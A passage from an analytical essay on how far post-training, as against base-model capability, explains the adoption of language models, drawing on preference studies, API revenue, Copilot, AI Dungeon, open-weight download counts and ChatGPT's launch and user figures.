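The original result for Llama-2-70B held up on the first turn, but most newer models did clearly better with tuning. The gap was largest on the second turn, where GPT-4 scored 9.03 with tuning and 5.04 without it. Part of that gap came from the prompt, which contained no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-ups to the examples for Llama-3.1-8B, its second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the 7.73 scored by Meta's tuned version. Adding more examples helped at first, but the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30.

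They also found that much of URIAL's success came from its settings rather than its examples. Lin's team had set the model to choose its most likely token every time and had penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with about 7.00 with URIAL. Tuned models did well under almost any settings. That reliability is part of what a customer gets from tuning, but tests that use the best settings for every model don't measure it.

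GPT-4 scored these answers instead of people, so the scores only approximate human preference. In Zhou's tests, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers about as often as the workers agreed with one another. Still, the pattern makes sense. By 2024, a careful prompt could replace a good deal of tuning for a single question, but much less for a conversation.

### Whether tuning only reveals what is there

The debate over the superficial alignment hypothesis used vague terms. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) pointed out that earlier experiments showed only that simple methods work to some degree and didn't measure how much of tuning is superficial. Other critics argued that if the base model already had the abilities, a little tuning should bring performance to its ceiling, but on many tasks performance keeps rising with much more training.

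Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that both sides could test. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can make use of the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $P_\theta$ is a program with access to those weights, and $\text{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, including any prompt, training examples or weight changes it contains. A program containing a short prompt is therefore shorter than one containing a large set of training examples. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available.

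The shortest program is impossible to compute, so the team looked for short ones that worked. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on three open models. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, was sometimes enough for strong performance. But getting the strongest performance from a pre-trained model could take megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut the length needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude.

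On this account, both sides of the debate were partly right, because pre-training makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it far easier to get. Ease of access may be most of what matters for adoption, since few users would write even a short program to get an answer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. OpenAI's few-shot prompt would have counted as very short, although two people had each spent an hour looking for one.

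Tuning can also hide or damage what a base model knows. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), the base version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.88 on a test of factual recall, and the tuned version scored 0.59. The researchers also gave the tuned model the same text to complete as the base model, to check whether the wording of the questions explained the gap, and concluded that the tuned model had forgotten facts. But in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested knowledge of statistics about populations, tuned versions did as well as their base models or better overall in every model family. Some, including Gemma 3, did worse on individual tasks.

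Both tests used automatic scoring. They suggest that a system for looking up facts may work better with a base model, as the one in the Gemma comparison did, but they do not show which version people would rather talk to.

### Public ratings and the effect of style

LMArena, a public voting site, is the largest source of human judgements on recent models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues) described it under its original name, when it had more than 240,000 votes. Its voters ask their own questions, so they are more like real users than OpenAI's contractors were. A high rating could still come from either the base model or the tuning.

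The site's operators have at least tried to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. LMArena gives each model a strength $\beta$ and estimates the probability that model A beats model B as $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$, using the same function $\sigma$ as the reward model in RLHF. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style:

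$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

Here $z$ represents the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ represents how much each difference sways voters. The style features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, the calculation divides the difference between the answers by their combined length, so an answer of 520 tokens counts as 2% longer than one of 500, while an answer of 40 tokens counts as 33% longer than one of 20. With $\gamma$ in the equation, a model no longer gets a higher $\beta$ merely because its answers are longer.

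After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two smaller models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. After LMArena noticed that newer models had become more expressive, its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

Li and colleagues caution that they analysed existing votes rather than running an experiment. An answer that works through a problem in steps is both longer and more likely to be correct, so the correction may remove some of the effect of quality.

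The style term does not measure the contribution of post-training either, since tuning also affects whether a model understands the request and gets the answer right. Style is not necessarily a bias to remove when studying adoption, because people who find well-organised answers easier to use may come back for them.

People may also mistake a confident answer for a good one. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models tuned to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated these models highly, but the models did no better than their base models on standard benchmarks. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, well-structured style without its accuracy, and more imitation data brought the style closer without improving their answers to factual questions. Customers who act on an answer are more likely to discover its errors than judges who see it only once.

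## What demand there has been for untuned models

OpenAI sold GPT-3 for about seven months before it offered customers a tuned version, and it kept selling base models for years afterward. Those sales are a better guide to what people would pay for base capability alone than preference tests are. But OpenAI limited who could buy access and what they could build. The most successful early products also ran on models with some extra training, though not training to follow instructions.

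### The GPT-3 API

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and it was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI had started offering tuned models two months earlier, so some of that text may have come from them. OpenAI did not break the total down by application, and a few heavy users could have produced most of it.

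Untuned models brought in little revenue. OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022, according to a report by The Information that Taylor (2023) summarised for Fortune in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) cites company documents that projected a similar figure, just under $30 million. The total covers everything OpenAI sold, including the tuned models that became the default in January 2022, so base models brought in less. Figures for 2021 are less reliable. The research firm Sacra estimates annualised revenue of $36 million for that year, but its estimate for 2022 is $200 million, about seven times what the other sources report.

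Word counts can make demand for GPT-3 look far larger than spending does. At 4.5 billion words a day, the model would have generated 1.6 trillion words in a year. If traffic in 2022 was at least that high, OpenAI earned at most $17 per million words, or less than $2 for a novel-length text.

### How developers made a base model useful

People usually got useful work out of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. Suppose a shop wants to sort emails into refunds, deliveries and complaints. Its developer lists a few old emails, each followed by the right label, then adds a new email and leaves its label blank. The model's most likely next word is one of the three labels.

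OpenAI automated this trick in its Classifications endpoint, which searched the customer's labelled examples for those most relevant to each new text and put them in the prompt. OpenAI said the results often matched those of the best fine-tuned models. Its Answers endpoint similarly searched documents for relevant passages and added them to the prompt before GPT-3 wrote a reply, so a company could build a support bot without fine-tuning.

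The search company Algolia used GPT-3 in a question-answering product. In tests on 2.1 million news articles, Algolia measured precision of at least 91% and could answer complex questions four times as often as with BERT, an older Google language model. Another company, Viable, used GPT-3 to summarise customer feedback. OpenAI chose these cases to promote its service, but they show that companies could use GPT-3 for ordinary office work with enough preparation.

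Developers could also fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data. This changes the model's weights, so it is post-training in the broad sense, but a model fine-tuned on a shop's old emails learns to handle similar emails rather than to follow requests in general.

Many of the successful products hid the prompt, so the public never had to learn how to write for a base model. Users typed what they would have typed anyway, such as a line of code or a move in a game, and the software turned it into text for the model to continue.

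### GitHub Copilot

Programming suits a base model because a half-finished program is already a good prompt. GitHub Copilot reads what a programmer has written and suggests what comes next. It ran on Codex, a model that OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT on computer code, as Kahn describes. This fine-tuning taught the model to predict code, just as pre-training had taught it to predict web pages. Programmers could describe what they wanted in a plain-language comment, since real programs often contain a comment followed by the code it describes.

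Codex is good evidence about demand for models without instruction or chat tuning. It is weaker evidence about demand for base models straight from general pre-training, because OpenAI had trained it further on code.

GitHub ran a limited preview of Copilot from June 2021 and began selling it a year later for $10 a month. By late July 2022 it had 400,000 subscribers, CIO Dive reported. At the annual price of $100, that many paying subscribers would bring in $40 million a year, more than OpenAI's revenue for 2022. The real amount may have been lower, because the count may include students and open-source maintainers, who got Copilot free. In early 2023 The Express Tribune reported that more than a million people had used Copilot, and that GitHub's chief executive had said it wrote up to 35% or 40% of the code in a file.

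Copilot's first 400,000 subscribers signed up before ChatGPT existed and before Copilot had a chat feature. Their subscriptions are the clearest sign that many people would pay for a model without instruction or chat tuning.

Copilot's later growth is harder to attribute. Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot* says Copilot reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within two years. That period ended in 2023 if it began with the preview, or in 2024 if it began with the public launch. GitHub was already adding Copilot Chat by November 2023, according to Semafor's *GitHub’s AI coding assistant, Copilot, is a moneymaker*. The Decoder reported that in 2024 Copilot accounted for more than 40% of GitHub's revenue growth and had 77,000 organisations as customers.

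By spring 2025, GitHub Copilot had over 15 million users, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Windows Central's *Over 15 million developers now use this AI coding tool from Microsoft* also describes a new agent mode, in which Copilot finds and fixes errors in its own code. Chat and agent features depend heavily on post-training, so Copilot's current number of users is weak evidence of demand for untuned models.

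### AI Dungeon and copywriting tools

In AI Dungeon, a text adventure made by the startup Latitude, the player types an action and a model writes what happens next. The model only has to continue a story, and an odd turn in the plot does little harm. The first version used an early release of GPT-2, and several thousand people downloaded it. After OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Latitude's founder, Nick Walton, launched a second version that 100,000 people played within a week, according to TechBuzz News' *AI Dungeon maker Latitude raises $3.3 million to create endless gaming*.

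In 2020 Latitude added a GPT-3 model called Dragon for players who paid $10 a month. Walton told Publishers Weekly (*AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, 2020) that players "could tell very clearly" when they were using GPT-3, and that many offered to pay for it. The game stayed much the same while the model behind it became stronger, so this is close to a test of base capability alone. But the test is informal, because Walton was describing his own product and gave no figures for how many players paid or stayed.

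Dragon was also a modified version of GPT-3, which Latitude fine-tuned on data from the game and refined by comparing versions in live tests. Walton (2020) added that the company used settings chosen for the game and cut off unfinished sentences at the end of a response. This post-training and product design made the model a better storyteller without making it an assistant.

AI Dungeon later used other models, including a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open base model. By 2023 Dragon ran on Jurassic-2 Mid, a 17-billion-parameter model from AI21, according to Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* (2023). According to an undated entry in Latitude's *Product Updates*, new subscribers would get ChatGPT by default instead of AI21's Dragon. That cannot have happened before March 2023, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's model to developers. So even a game built on continuing text got a chat-tuned default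 for new subscribers, though the switch also changed the base model and the supplier.

Copywriting tools such as Jasper sold the same kind of convenience to marketers. Customers filled in a form with a product name and a few selling points, and the software built a prompt from them. They could then pick the best of several drafts and edit it, which made unreliable output easier to tolerate. But Jasper launched in 2021, when OpenAI was already offering tuned models, so its growth is evidence of demand for base models only to the extent that it used them. Copywriting tools are therefore weaker evidence than Copilot, whose model is known.

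### Waiting list, usage rules and price

The waiting list limited how many people used GPT-3 directly, but it probably helped AI Dungeon. The game had 1.5 million monthly players, including those who played free on weaker models, when it was one of the few ways for a novice to try GPT-3. Simonite (2021) reported in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* that OpenAI had given Latitude early access and used the game in its marketing. Walton noticed people using the game to test GPT-3's general abilities. To stop them from reaching the API through the game, Latitude had GPT-2 write the first response to any custom prompt. Some players had come for the model rather than the stories, and they would have been OpenAI's customers if it had given them access.

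OpenAI's rules also shaped which products existed. The company required developers to add safeguards such as usage limits, identity checks or human review before an application went live. Its content filter erred on the side of caution, so it flagged harmless text more often. Such rules restrict a tool that sorts emails less than they restrict an open-ended chatbot.

But limited access cannot fully explain the low revenue. OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021 and made tuned models the default two months later, yet it took in only $28 million in 2022. If either the waiting list or the lack of instruction tuning had been the only barrier to a mass market, sales should have jumped that year. By August 2023 OpenAI was earning about $80 million a month, nearly three times its revenue for all of 2022. By then it had added chat tuning, a free chat window, a subscription and a stronger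 model, GPT-4.

Price cuts are a poor explanation for that jump in revenue, although they may explain much of the growth in use. If the price elasticity of demand were 1.1, close to Demirer and colleagues' estimate, a tenfold price cut would raise use nearly thirteenfold but revenue by only about a quarter. Their estimate is for small price changes in a later market, so this calculation is only rough.

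The chat interface cannot explain all of the growth in adoption, because developers' spending also grew. Willison (2024) quotes the New York Times as reporting that OpenAI expected $1 billion in 2024 from other businesses using its technology, alongside $2.7 billion from ChatGPT. That $1 billion is about 36 times OpenAI's total revenue in 2022. ChatGPT's fame must have brought in many of these customers, and the models had stronger bases as well as better tuning. In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* reported that the API had added about $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in a single month. Nearly every language model on the API was tuned at the time.

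### What customers chose when OpenAI offered both

For about a year, OpenAI's customers could choose between GPT-3 and the early InstructGPT models, which were in beta from January 2021. Leike told Kahn that beta customers and the company's human reviewers much preferred InstructGPT's responses. People who sign up to test a new model may be more inclined to like it, and Leike was speaking for OpenAI, which sold both models.

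Traffic is better evidence than Leike's impression. VentureBeat reported in January 2022 that about half of the API's traffic was going through InstructGPT before OpenAI made it the default. Customers who did nothing stayed on GPT-3, and those who switched might have to rewrite prompts that already worked. VentureBeat also describes the beta as a pilot with select customers, so some of those who stayed on GPT-3 may not have had access to InstructGPT. About half of the traffic is a strong result for an optional model under those conditions.

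The other half of the traffic was still on other models a year after tuned ones first became available. This was a smaller shift than the contractors' clear preference for InstructGPT, even over carefully prompted GPT-3, might suggest. Some customers were presumably slow to switch, while others had fine-tuned GPT-3 on their own data or already got good enough answers from it.

The traffic split also doesn't show how much InstructGPT added to total demand. Many of the customers who switched would have kept using GPT-3 if OpenAI had released nothing else. InstructGPT could have reached half of the traffic by attracting new customers, by replacing GPT-3 in existing uses, or by producing longer answers.

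By July 2023, base models accounted for less than 3% of GPT use on the OpenAI API. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* reported that the chat version of the API, introduced that March, accounted for 97%, and the remaining 3% included tuned models such as text-davinci-003. But customers were not choosing on equal terms, because OpenAI offered its strongest model, GPT-4, only with chat tuning. It had also cut the cost of running ChatGPT and passed the savings on to chat API customers.

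### The withdrawal of OpenAI's base models

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would retire the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, partly to free computing capacity. It replaced the four base models with two new ones, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and moved applications over automatically. Anyone who had fine-tuned an old model had to repeat the training on a newer one. OpenAI also said it had no plans to release new models through the older text-completion API.

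After GPT-3, low use of base models on OpenAI's API partly reflected what the company chose to sell. Customers could compare GPT-3 with a tuned version, but OpenAI never put the base version of GPT-4 on general sale. Nobody knows how many developers would have paid for it. They might have got better results from a few examples in the prompt than they had with GPT-3, or found even less reason to put up with the inconvenience of using a base model.

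OpenAI kept the two replacement models available for more than two years. OpenAI's *babbage-002* lists the smaller one at $0.40 per million tokens. The guide *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both and lists small tuned models to replace them. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the date for versions that customers had fine-tuned. OpenAI's November 2026 list of upcoming retirements includes neither model.

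OpenAI is also closing its custom fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will be unable to start training runs. Developers on OpenAI's API are losing both the base models and the standard way to do their own post-training.

### Downloads of open-weight models

Some companies publish the weights of their models, often with the base and tuned versions side by side. Both versions are free, so price doesn't affect the choice between them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists the ten most downloaded models in each size class on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In six cases, a base model and its tuned version both made the list. The table shows their downloads up to 23 May 2026, in millions.

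| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Tuned downloads per base download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.1 | 42.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.4 | 68.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.3 | 42.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.4 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.8 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 20.6 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

The table makes base models look more popular than they are, because it leaves out pairs in which only the tuned version made the top ten. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B had 152.4 million downloads. Its base version missed the top ten for its size class, where the lowest entry had 30.2 million, so people downloaded the tuned version at least five times as often. For Llama-3.1-70B, the ratio was at least six. Llama-2-7B was an exception, as its base version made the top ten but its chat version did not.

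Demand for base models looks surprisingly high, given that they supposedly need tuning before most people can use them. The main reason is that developers often download a base model to tune it. If a company downloads a base model once, trains it on customer-service conversations and uses the result in a product with a million users, Hugging Face records one download of a base model and none of a tuned one, although all of those users used a tuned model.

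DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained it on text generated by its own reasoning model, R1, and published the result. That version had 24.7 million downloads, compared with 22.2 million for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same base. The popularity of DeepSeek's version depended on both Alibaba's pre-training and DeepSeek's post-training.

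A fine-tuned model on Hugging Face can carry a tag naming the exact model it came from, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Lambert and Brand used these tags to count derivatives and found that, by February 2026, 69% of new ones started from Qwen models. Some derivatives start from an instruction-tuned version, so the 69% measures the popularity of the Qwen family rather than of its base models alone.

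Researchers then have to decide which model gets the credit for a download. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, use the term "recursive attribution" for crediting downloads of a fine-tuned model to the original model and its developer. They consider it valid to credit either the original or the derivative. This is the same problem as dividing a gain between two inputs that depend on each other.

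Automatic downloads distort the comparison further. Longpre and colleagues found that old software keeps downloading models that hardly anyone uses. For instance, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads OPT-125M, a small base model from 2022, whenever it runs certain tests. Longpre's team counted only one download per user per day and, for some analyses, only models less than a year old.

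Automation may also explain the strange result for Llama-3.1-405B, whose base version had five times as many downloads as its tuned one. The base model takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, so it is hard to believe that people downloaded 20 million full copies. Lambert and Brand's data count any request to the address that hosts a model's files. Downloads can also understate use, because a large company may download a model once and serve it for years from its own computers.

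The trend is still towards tuned models. Longpre and colleagues used trained annotators to record how developers made each week's most downloaded models. Instruction-tuned models rose from 0.1% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 6.5% in 2025, and models trained with RLHF rose from 0.1% to 4.1%. These shares look small because the total includes models for images, speech and search, and models that generate text made up only 20.3% of downloads in 2025.

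### Where base models are still in use

Traffic reflects actual use more closely than downloads do. A common source of traffic data is OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026) drew on 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, and Lambert and Brand obtained monthly figures for the ten open models with the most traffic. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, both tuned models, accounted for up to 75.6% of the tokens in those monthly figures in June 2025, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, also tuned, reached 27.2% in January 2026, the month after its release.

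A base model with modest traffic would not appear in a top ten, and it can get traffic only if a company hosts it. Longpre and colleagues also warn that OpenRouter has a limited set of models and users, and that its figures favour models without an API elsewhere. The ranking therefore shows that most OpenRouter customers use tuned models, but it does not measure the demand for base models.

Even in fiction, where one would most expect base models to survive, tuned models must be doing a good deal of the writing. Roleplay and storytelling make up about 52% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, according to HackerNoon's summary of the 100-trillion-token study, and tuned models account for most open-model traffic. ChatGPT similarly took over as the default in AI Dungeon. The ability to continue a story comes from pre-training, but players also want the model to stay in character and accept corrections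 over many turns, and tuning helps with that.

Base models also remain useful to researchers studying what tuning changes. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the style of several models and treated davinci-002 as its most important base model, because newer base models, such as those in the Llama and Mistral families, may have been trained on text written by other language models. Recent web pages probably include many chatbot answers, so a model may now learn in pre-training some of what earlier developers had to add in post-training.

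## What the ChatGPT launch shows

OpenAI had been selling models built on GPT-3.5 for eight months when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company's revenue for all of 2022 was about $28 million, yet a million people signed up for ChatGPT in five days. The launch comes close to a natural experiment because the base model stayed the same. But the training, interface, price and publicity all changed within days, so it is hard to tell how much of the adoption came from post-training.

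### What changed and what stayed the same

OpenAI added conversations to the training data and ran more RLHF. It replaced the Playground with a chat window that kept earlier messages on the screen. It also made the product free.

OpenAI had dropped the API's waiting list a year before ChatGPT launched, so ChatGPT's lack of one, which people often mention, was not new. New API accounts also came with $18 of free credit. In autumn 2022, the largest models cost $0.02 per thousand tokens, so the credit covered 900,000 tokens, or roughly 675,000 words of prompts and answers. Someone could have talked to a tuned GPT-3.5 model for weeks without paying. Few people outside software did, presumably because OpenAI presented the API as a tool for developers and most of the public had never heard of it.

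Publicity is harder to treat as a separate cause. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with "zero fanfare", as Heaven put it in MIT Technology Review in March 2023, and saw it as a research preview for collecting feedback. Schulman said that his Twitter feed then filled with screenshots of it. People posted them because the answers impressed or amused them, so some of the publicity resulted from post-training, and from an interface that produced exchanges short enough to fit in a screenshot. Holding publicity constant while removing post-training would therefore miss part of post-training's effect.

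The base model changed little between InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and for most users it changed little for more than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Fedus, one of the scientists who built ChatGPT, told Heaven that the team had fine-tuned it from the same language model as InstructGPT, meaning the GPT-3.5 version. When OpenAI added GPT-4 to ChatGPT in March 2023, only subscribers could use it, and the free version kept using GPT-3.5 models into 2024. However, OpenAI made the model much cheaper to run in that time and has not explained everything it changed to do so.

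OpenAI already had a stronger base model, GPT-4, when it launched ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel in the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. Its first instruction-tuned versions gave some amazing answers, but they also made things up and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged" output. OpenAI judged them unready and first released a chat model built on the weaker base. This shows what OpenAI thought the public would tolerate, but the public never got to choose between the two models.

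### The makers' explanations

ChatGPT's developers agreed that the underlying model had not suddenly become more capable. Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. That slightly overstates the time, since the first tuned model on GPT-3.5 went on sale in March 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT's launch. Schulman said benchmark scores barely differed, which is compatible with a large difference in use because people's questions are often less clear than those in standard benchmarks. He told Heaven that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent" and that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it.

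The team had been careful not to present ChatGPT as a big advance, because its method was so close to InstructGPT's. But Fedus said the conversational data turned out to have "a big positive impact", and he gave it more credit than any other part of the training. He didn't say how the team measured the impact, so he may have been describing contractors' ratings, the public's response or his own impression.

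Leike's account of what contractors rewarded gives some idea of what ChatGPT learned from the new data. The contractors preferred answers that asked a follow-up question when a request was unclear, and they marked down the model for claiming an identity or ability it lacked. They also liked the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which nobody had written into the system and which became one of ChatGPT's best-known phrases.

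Some of ChatGPT's behavior took very little training. Schulman told Patel that early versions would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. The team wrote about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things, and mixed them with the rest of the data. The fix carried over to abilities that the examples did not cover. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that 30 dialogues greatly improved LIMA's conversations. This suggests that a rival with a comparable base model could have copied this part of ChatGPT with few examples once it knew what to copy.

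The chat format also improved the training. For the earlier instruction models, contractors judged how well a model continued a text "in a nice or helpful way", which Schulman called a poorly defined task that confused both the model and the labellers. In a chat, contractors had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, and the model ended up with a more coherent personality. Building a chat product therefore changed what contractors taught the model, so even within OpenAI the interface and the post-training were not separate.

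These accounts all come from people with a stake in the answer. Schulman helped invent PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI's RLHF, and Leike led the team that had championed RLHF. They are reliable sources on what they did to the model, but, as Leike admitted, they knew little more than anyone else about why users liked it.

### The private test

Before the launch, OpenAI let friends and family use ChatGPT. These testers had a tuned model, a chat window and free access, but few other users to learn from. Fedus said the private beta made the team think people might really enjoy the product, and Schulman told Heaven that testers had positive impressions. Schulman later said that testers liked it but didn't rave about it, and that after the release users taught one another what it was good for.

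The testers' muted reaction suggests that much of the demand for ChatGPT depended on people seeing what others had done with it. If the model, the chat window and the price had been enough by themselves, the testers should have been about as excited as the public. The comparison is imperfect, because the testers had earlier versions of the model, and friends of AI researchers may be unusually hard to impress with a language model.

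Growth of this kind can turn small differences between products into large differences in adoption. In a made-up example, 10,000 people try a chatbot in the first round, and each brings in 0.9 new users on average. After 20 rounds, only about 1,200 new people are joining per round. If each user brings in 1.1 instead, about 67,000 are joining. A modest improvement in the answers could therefore decide whether a product spreads or fades. A lower price or a simpler sign-up page could do the same, and whichever change came last would look like the cause.

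### How close OpenAI already was

Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman didn't remember which models the service covered, but said an outsider could have used GPT-3.5 to make "something decently close". He argued that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble learning from even excellent answers when it may not be able to produce them itself. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs.

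That procedure is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so Schulman was describing the best substitute for RLHF. He thought it would have come "pretty close", though the work would have been "non-trivial". He is unusually credible here because a specialist in reinforcement learning has little reason to play down its importance. But he was guessing about the quality of a model that nobody built, and a slightly worse model might have attracted far fewer users.

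Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released another instruction model trained with reinforcement learning, which must be text-davinci-003. Schulman said this model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT with a chat wrapper, which is software that adds the earlier messages to each new prompt and shows the reply in a chat window. The model was good at writing and poetry, but worse at getting facts right and recognising its own limits.

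Because text-davinci-003 had already been through RLHF, Schulman's remark is evidence that the final layer of post-training, the dialogue data, made only a moderate difference to quality. It doesn't show that the chat window mattered more than the training as a whole, since we can't infer from it how a chat window on the untuned GPT-3.5 base would have done. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Fedus's "big positive impact", unless the dialogue data greatly improved conversation and left the two models similar at most other things.

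Schulman's guess never got a market test, because text-davinci-003 went on sale only two days before ChatGPT appeared. Nobody built a hit chatbot on its predecessor, text-davinci-002, in its eight months on sale, but the reason could be either that model's purely supervised training or OpenAI's rules on open-ended products.

### User numbers since the launch

OpenAI has announced a new count every few months, usually of weekly users. The Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) gives the company's figures up to August 2024, and Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts* gives the figure for December 2024. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on March and August 2025. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* covers October 2025, and eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly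 Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) covers February 2026. A Serbian news site's *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026) reports the latest figure, from OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026.

Outside estimates usually count monthly users, which gives a higher total than a weekly count. The bank UBS based its estimate for January 2023 on web traffic. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* reports an estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research firm, that covers the mobile app.

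| Date | Users | What the figure counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2022 | 1 million | Sign-ups in five days | OpenAI |
| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly users | Estimate by UBS |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | 300 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | 500 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
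| August 2025 | 700 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | 1 billion | Monthly users of the app | Estimate by Sensor Tower |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | OpenAI |

The table leaves out the billion active users that OpenAI announced in July 2026 (reported by CTV News) because that figure covered all of the company's products.

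Only the first few rows bear directly on the launch. A year after the release, ChatGPT had a twelfth of the weekly users it had in September 2026. The rest of the growth came after OpenAI introduced stronger base models, new kinds of post-training and features such as voice and web search. The launch may have contributed to this later growth by making ChatGPT the name people thought of first. But the early lead did not keep rivals out of the chatbot app market, where the analytics firm Apptopia estimates that ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

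Most of these users don't pay. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts, or about one in twelve of its weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Some of the others would have paid without a free option, but it is hard to believe that most would have. Free access therefore explains much of the number of users. It explains less of the revenue, although many subscribers probably started on the free version.

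### What people used the API and ChatGPT for

If the launch had only made the same product easier to reach, people might have used ChatGPT for much the same things as the API. Ouyang and colleagues sorted a sample of API prompts by purpose and found that 45.6% were for generating text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12.4% were open questions, which the model had to answer from its own knowledge, and 11.2% were for brainstorming. Chat made up 8.4%, even though OpenAI did not yet have a chat product.

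The sample is a reasonable match for ChatGPT in that it shows what individuals tried by hand. It consisted of prompts that people had typed into the Playground for early tuned models, with no more than 200 from any one customer, and it excluded traffic from finished applications. But these people had applied for access to a developer's tool, some while planning a product.

People used ChatGPT more for advice and information than for writing. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified messages with automated methods so researchers didn't have to read them. In mid-2025, practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of use. Writing and seeking information each made up about 24%. The sample covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

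Even the writing requests differed from the API's typical task. About two-thirds of them asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied, according to National Review's summary of the study. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of all messages, and programming 4.2%. The programming figure is low because the study covered only ChatGPT, and many programmers use models through an editor or the API.

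People who want advice or tutoring need a model that addresses their question and can handle the next one. GPT-3 did both badly without tuning, so we would expect this change in uses if post-training had opened a new market. We would also expect it if OpenAI had shown the same model to schoolchildren and parents instead of software developers. The two samples differ in both post-training and audience, and they also use different categories and come from different years.

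The mix of uses can change considerably with time alone. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to 24% a year later, even though the product remained a free chat window. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% over about the same period. Some of the difference between how people used the API in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2025 is therefore probably due to time rather than the launch.

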